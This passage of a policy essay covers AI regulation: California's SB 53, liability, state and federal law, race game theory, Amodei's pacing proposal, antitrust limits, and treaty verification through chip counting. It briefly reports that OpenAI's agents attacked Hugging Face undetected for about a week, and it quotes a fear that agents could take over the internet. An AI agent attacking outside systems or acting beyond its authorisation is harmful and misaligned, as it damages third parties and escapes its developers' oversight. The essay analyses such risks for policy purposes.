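OpenAI asked California for stronger rules a month after it disclosed that attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, with stronger cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company's letter to Newsom also called for shutdown controls and independent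 audits.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls the new position a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom that year did not name the bill. Either way, the proposals address a weakness in the law, which mostly covers what developers publish and report.

OpenAI could also write these duties into its Frontier Governance Framework without waiting for California to act. SB 53 would then make them enforceable, but only against OpenAI. Its competitors would not bear the same costs, which is a good reason for OpenAI to prefer a law that covers everyone.

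### What lawsuits and insurance can do

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. An early release might earn a developer $500 million but carry a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident. If the developer had to compensate every victim, it would bear the expected loss of $1 billion. It would then no longer gain from releasing early, and no regulator would have to tell it which tests to run.

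People have begun suing AI companies over injuries. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes chatbot characters, to proceed over her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product, so the rules on defective products could apply. New EU rules that take effect on December 9, 2026 also count software as a product, and people injured by a defect will not have to prove the developer was careless.

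But no company could pay $1 trillion. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, an accident could cost it no more than that, and its average loss would fall to $100 million. The early release would be profitable again, even though the danger to everyone else had not changed.

Compulsory insurance can help because the developer pays for the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer would charge more for a dangerous model and could insist on inspections. The owners of American nuclear plants must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of larger accidents, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Above that limit, Congress would decide who pays, so the public still carries the worst risk. Insurers would also have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and some have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

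The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still can. Under this rule, Hugging Face might win far more than the cost of repairing its systems. But judges would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been when none occurred, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

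Some harms are also hard to trace. A criminal might use three models to plan an attack, and if one was free to download, its developer would have no record of what it contributed. Even OpenAI, with full access to its records, took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The state safety laws do not make this easier. New York's law expressly creates no right for private people to sue and leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible.

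### Washington and the states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override it or a court can strike it down. California's SB 53 yields to any federal law that overrides it and allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

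Illinois passed its law despite the administration's opposition. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer would gain little by preparing less careful safety tests for customers in other states, such as Ohio, so people there get some protection too, though they had no vote on the rules.

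OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, it warned about a "patchwork of state rules" and asked how the United States could have won the Space Race under such rules (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026 the states' rules had become similar. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed basing a federal framework on them, with a stronger role for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared around the same time.

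The administration has preferred voluntary measures. In late September 2026, Trump said technology leaders had signed an accord to "self-police" AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives endorsed self-regulation in Washington while Newsom was considering that year's bills. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had backed four California bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

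If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal copy of the Illinois law, developers would have one set of rules and the public would lose little. If it cancelled the state laws and relied on voluntary standards, no American authority could penalise OpenAI for the breach itself when it broke its Frontier Governance Framework. Because Congress and the president will be divided from January 2027, the states will probably remain the main regulators for some time.

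### Cost, capture and China

Safety rules can be expensive. OpenAI says that securing its training and evaluation has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that requiring the same security of every company could create a "moat" around established ones, because newer ones would struggle to pay for it. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary.

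The revenue threshold addresses much of this concern for now. A startup with $50 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. It must still report incidents and publish basic information if it trains a model above the computing threshold, but few startups can afford to train one that large. The concern would be stronger if legislators lowered the revenue threshold while adding expensive duties such as constant monitoring.

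Large companies also help to write the rules. They know the most about the technology, and they can propose duties that they already fulfil. Legislators should therefore ask independent experts to check such proposals, but a rule that suits OpenAI can still make the public safer. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's audit laws on the grounds that a separate state system would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

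How much a law would reduce the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a law requires a month of testing before each release while research on the next model continues. Every release comes a month later, so the lead falls to five months and stays there. If the law instead stopped all research for one month every year, the lead would disappear after six years. The state laws do neither, since they mostly require publication and reporting.

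Some safety rules even protect the American lead in AI. All three states require large developers to describe how they prevent the theft of model weights, and a thief who copied the weights of the best American model would gain in a day what took its developer months to build. New York's law also covers foreign companies that offer large models there, although the state could do little about a model that anyone can download.

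### When the government wants fewer limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted looser limits on the use of AI than Anthropic did. Anthropic was supplying Claude to the military but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Most proposals for regulation are based on the opposite assumption, that the government wants stricter limits than the company does.

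Anthropic refused. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

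The department had a serious argument against letting a supplier forbid lawful uses of its product. Doing so would give a private company an unauthorized say in military policy, for which elected officials answer to voters. But a company can normally decide what it sells, and the government could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed that contract.

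The state safety laws would not have helped Anthropic hold its position. California and New York both define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Anthropic therefore had only its own policy and its contract to limit military uses that were lawful but dangerous, and the government could punish it for insisting on those limits. Congress could settle the question by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into federal law, which would bind the department whichever company supplied the AI.

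## Agreements among rival companies and countries

Even a charter that bound its company perfectly would not bind anyone else. If Anthropic held back a dangerous model for a year, OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer could release a similar one in the meantime.

### A race that neither company wants

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety work or speed up. The invented scores below rate each outcome for each company, based on its profits and the chance of a disaster that would hurt it too.

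| | B slows down | B speeds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A scores 6, B scores 6 | A scores 1, B scores 8 |
| A speeds up | A scores 8, B scores 1 | A scores 3, B scores 3 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to speed up or slow down, and score points depending on what both do. If B slows down, A gets 8 by speeding up and 6 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 3 by speeding up and 1 by slowing down. Speeding up is 2 points better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both speed up and get 3 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had slowed down. A charter that forced A to slow down whatever B did would leave A with 1 and give B 8.

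Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, worked out when a company should cooperate in such a game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is better for A when 6p + 1(1 − p) is greater than 8p + 3(1 − p). With these scores it never is, because the right-hand side is always 2 larger. Even if A trusted B completely to slow down, A would do better by not slowing down itself.

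Trust starts to matter when a company gains less by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose customers and courts punished a company for doing this, cutting its score from 8 to 5. A would then do better by slowing down if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues list three other changes that help: a larger gain when both companies slow down, a smaller loss for one that slows down alone, and a larger loss when both race.

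A penalty can make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does. Suppose both companies in the table agree to slow down, and a company that breaks the agreement loses 3 points. Speeding up then scores 5 if the rival keeps its word and 0 if it doesn't, while slowing down scores 6 and 1. But a company loses those points only if someone catches it. Cheating gains 2 points before any penalty, so a 3-point penalty works only if the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. A 10-point penalty works if the chance is above 20%.

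Experience in other industries suggests that agreements among rivals need penalties. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a voluntary safety programme in the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can punish companies.

A company can also make its promise conditional on what the other does. Suppose A commits to slow down only if B does. B then gets 6 points if it slows down and 3 if it doesn't, and so does A, so B slows down. But once B has slowed down, A could gain 2 points by breaking its promise, so B needs a way to check that A is keeping it.

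Checking leads to cooperation more easily if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down until it catches the other speeding up, and then races for good. A company that cheats gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. It gains nothing on average by cheating if each round has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another. If the other company needs two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 63%. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, because a company might win it by cheating successfully once.

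Companies have also used conditions that let them weaken their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This rule protects OpenAI from falling behind, but if every developer had one like it, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

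Later research disputes how often rivals are in the situation the table describes. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race among many developers. When a developer could win quickly, those that ignored safety did better, at society's expense. But developers' interests conflicted with society's only at some levels of risk, so strict rules could do harm at other levels. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could ruin even the winner. Each country would then prefer to slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

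### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a way out of the race. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

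Amodei asks each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

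The only step Anthropic committed to immediately was admitting evaluators, and Amodei was not asking anyone to halt training. In Amodei's view, the slowdown also must not let China overtake the United States, so he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

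Starting with evaluators makes sense, because an agreement on pace is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Companies can also admit evaluators without consulting competitors. But Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm that earns so much from a developer has a reason not to upset it. A public agency could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and charging all the developers for their work.

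Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not outline any policy. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

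David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead without asking for permission. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies dominate the frontier and that customers and liability law already penalize companies for unpredictable models. If so, a company that slows down alone loses less than the table assumes. That is plausible for a short delay, and OpenAI did pause some training in September without an agreement. It is less plausible for a delay of a year or two, because OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough for either to overtake the other.

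The timing also made critics suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position does benefit the leader, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the terms, but the danger is just as real. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks the plan asks for too little and wants an indefinite international moratorium.

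On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is not legally enforceable, and its requirements concern how a company checks its models, so a company could meet them all while developing AI as fast as it liked.

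Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would bind companies that refuse to cooperate and avoid a legal problem that any private agreement on the pace of development would face.

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

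The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. But if competitors agree simply to fix prices or limit output, the agreement is illegal whatever its benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a justification from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

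Companies can cooperate in many ways without limiting output. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information about AI dangers with sharing information about cyberattacks, which federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies designed it properly. Developers could tell each other about weaknesses in their models, incidents and defences. They take a bigger legal risk if they discuss release dates, investment in training or the pace of research, though each company is free to slow down on its own.

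Competition law therefore makes conditional promises risky. According to Stan, the four consumers who sued over an alleged slowdown pact describe Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's reply as acceptance. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the strict rule on output would not require them to.

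Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover only certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers sued in September.

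Competition officials are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told The Verge that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The department is considering new guidance. This would help because, as the American Action Forum notes, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

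Kanter is probably right about sharing safety information, but whether rivals may agree on the pace of development is a separate question. The simplest solution is for Congress to set the limits. A company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation together. If Congress grants an exemption instead, it should set an end date, require officials to attend the talks and let smaller developers take part. Otherwise two companies could decide how much time their rivals get to catch up.

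### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments have arranged shared promises among AI companies before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define which levels of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties.

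Most of the leading American developers published a framework, and METR, the AI testing group, counted 12 companies with one in 2025. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and published a final version in August 2025. That month, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without publishing full safety information at the time. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

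The companies found it easier to keep their promise to publish a document than their promise to stop, which might put them behind their rivals. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but no government could penalise it for that.

### Treaties and how to check them

The United States and China face a version of the two-company problem, but no court can enforce a contract between them. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both describe the agreement this way. A warning about an escaped AI system could prevent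 a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither country agreed to any limits. Trump said afterwards that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

China has its own reason to refuse Amodei's plan, which asks it to accept limits while American export controls keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Amodei considers the export controls necessary for safety, but China would need something in return for accepting limits.

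In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and could restrict them. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation to certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or import products that rely on those countries' AI. These restrictions would give countries a reason to join even without a world court, but only if outsiders depended on buying the members' chips or selling products to them.

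Inspectors would probably start with chips, because a large training run needs so many that it is hard to hide. Suppose a treaty limited training to 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the limit in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. Inspectors could count the most advanced chips at the few factories that make them, then visit the data centres that buy them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips also save occasional snapshots of the model in training, so that inspectors could check whether a developer had reported its training honestly.

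These checks will get harder. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, training that needs 29,000 chips would need about 3,600 two years later. Governments already struggle to track chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped provide restricted chips to China. American officials spent months investigating the company before restricting sales to it.

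A treaty without inspections could leave a country that obeys it worse off than having no treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no routine inspections, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. AI inspections would have to catch a large violation before the violator gained a decisive lead, though they could miss some small experiments. Countries would also have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold military and commercial secrets.

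### Sharing the benefits with other countries

A US tax or public fund would pay US residents, who are about 4% of the world's population, while OpenAI's Charter refers to all humanity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing access to AI systems, resources such as computing power, and money. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the $10 a year per user is an assumption.

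| What to share | Example | Cost to those who give | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to AI | Free basic use for 1 billion people, at $10 each a year | $10 billion a year | The supplier can cut off access |
| Computing power | 50 public machines like Britain's Isambard-AI | About £11 billion, plus electricity and replacements | A recipient could use the machines for weapons |
| Revenue | A tenth of the payments from a US fund holding 10% of Anthropic and OpenAI | $940 million a year at first | Corrupt officials may take the money |

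Access to AI models is the cheapest benefit to provide to many people, and companies already provide some of it to win customers. But people need electricity, an internet connection and a model that works in their language, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so even cheap access does not reach everyone. Computing power gives a country more independence than access to models does, since its researchers can build systems for local needs. A rich country could reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the computers at home and letting foreign researchers use them remotely, but then it could also switch the computers off.

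Money lets recipients choose what they need most. Dividing $940 million among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them a little over $1 a year. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew a hundredfold in value, the same tenth would give each person about $117 a year, more than a tenth of what someone at that poverty line lives on. Giving them that tenth would reduce each American's yearly payment from $2,767 to about $2,490.

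A smaller proposal is closer to what governments might accept now. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to help poorer countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund would pay for training and equipment but would not give those countries a share in the profits from AI.

Poorer countries can also tax AI companies' sales to their residents without relying on anyone's generosity. The tax would raise little money until residents buy more from these companies, and a powerful country may object. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

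Rich countries have sometimes given a great deal. The American programme against HIV, which began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives. But rich countries have been less generous when they wanted the same scarce goods for themselves. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half, partly because rich countries had bought so much of the early supply. Advanced chips are also scarce, and rich countries want them too, so promises of computing power may be the first they break.

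Self-interest gives rival countries a better reason to share the benefits of AI. The United States and China both want other countries to use their technology, so each has to offer good terms as long as the other does. A country that wants others to accept inspections also has to offer them something in return. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under a similar agreement, countries could get AI services and computing power if they let inspectors monitor their largest data centres.

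The nuclear bargain also shows why inspections have to come with the technology. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Remote access to AI is safer to offer than a reactor because it is easier to withdraw. But a government that could lose its hospitals' AI in a diplomatic quarrel might prefer a less capable model it can download and keep.
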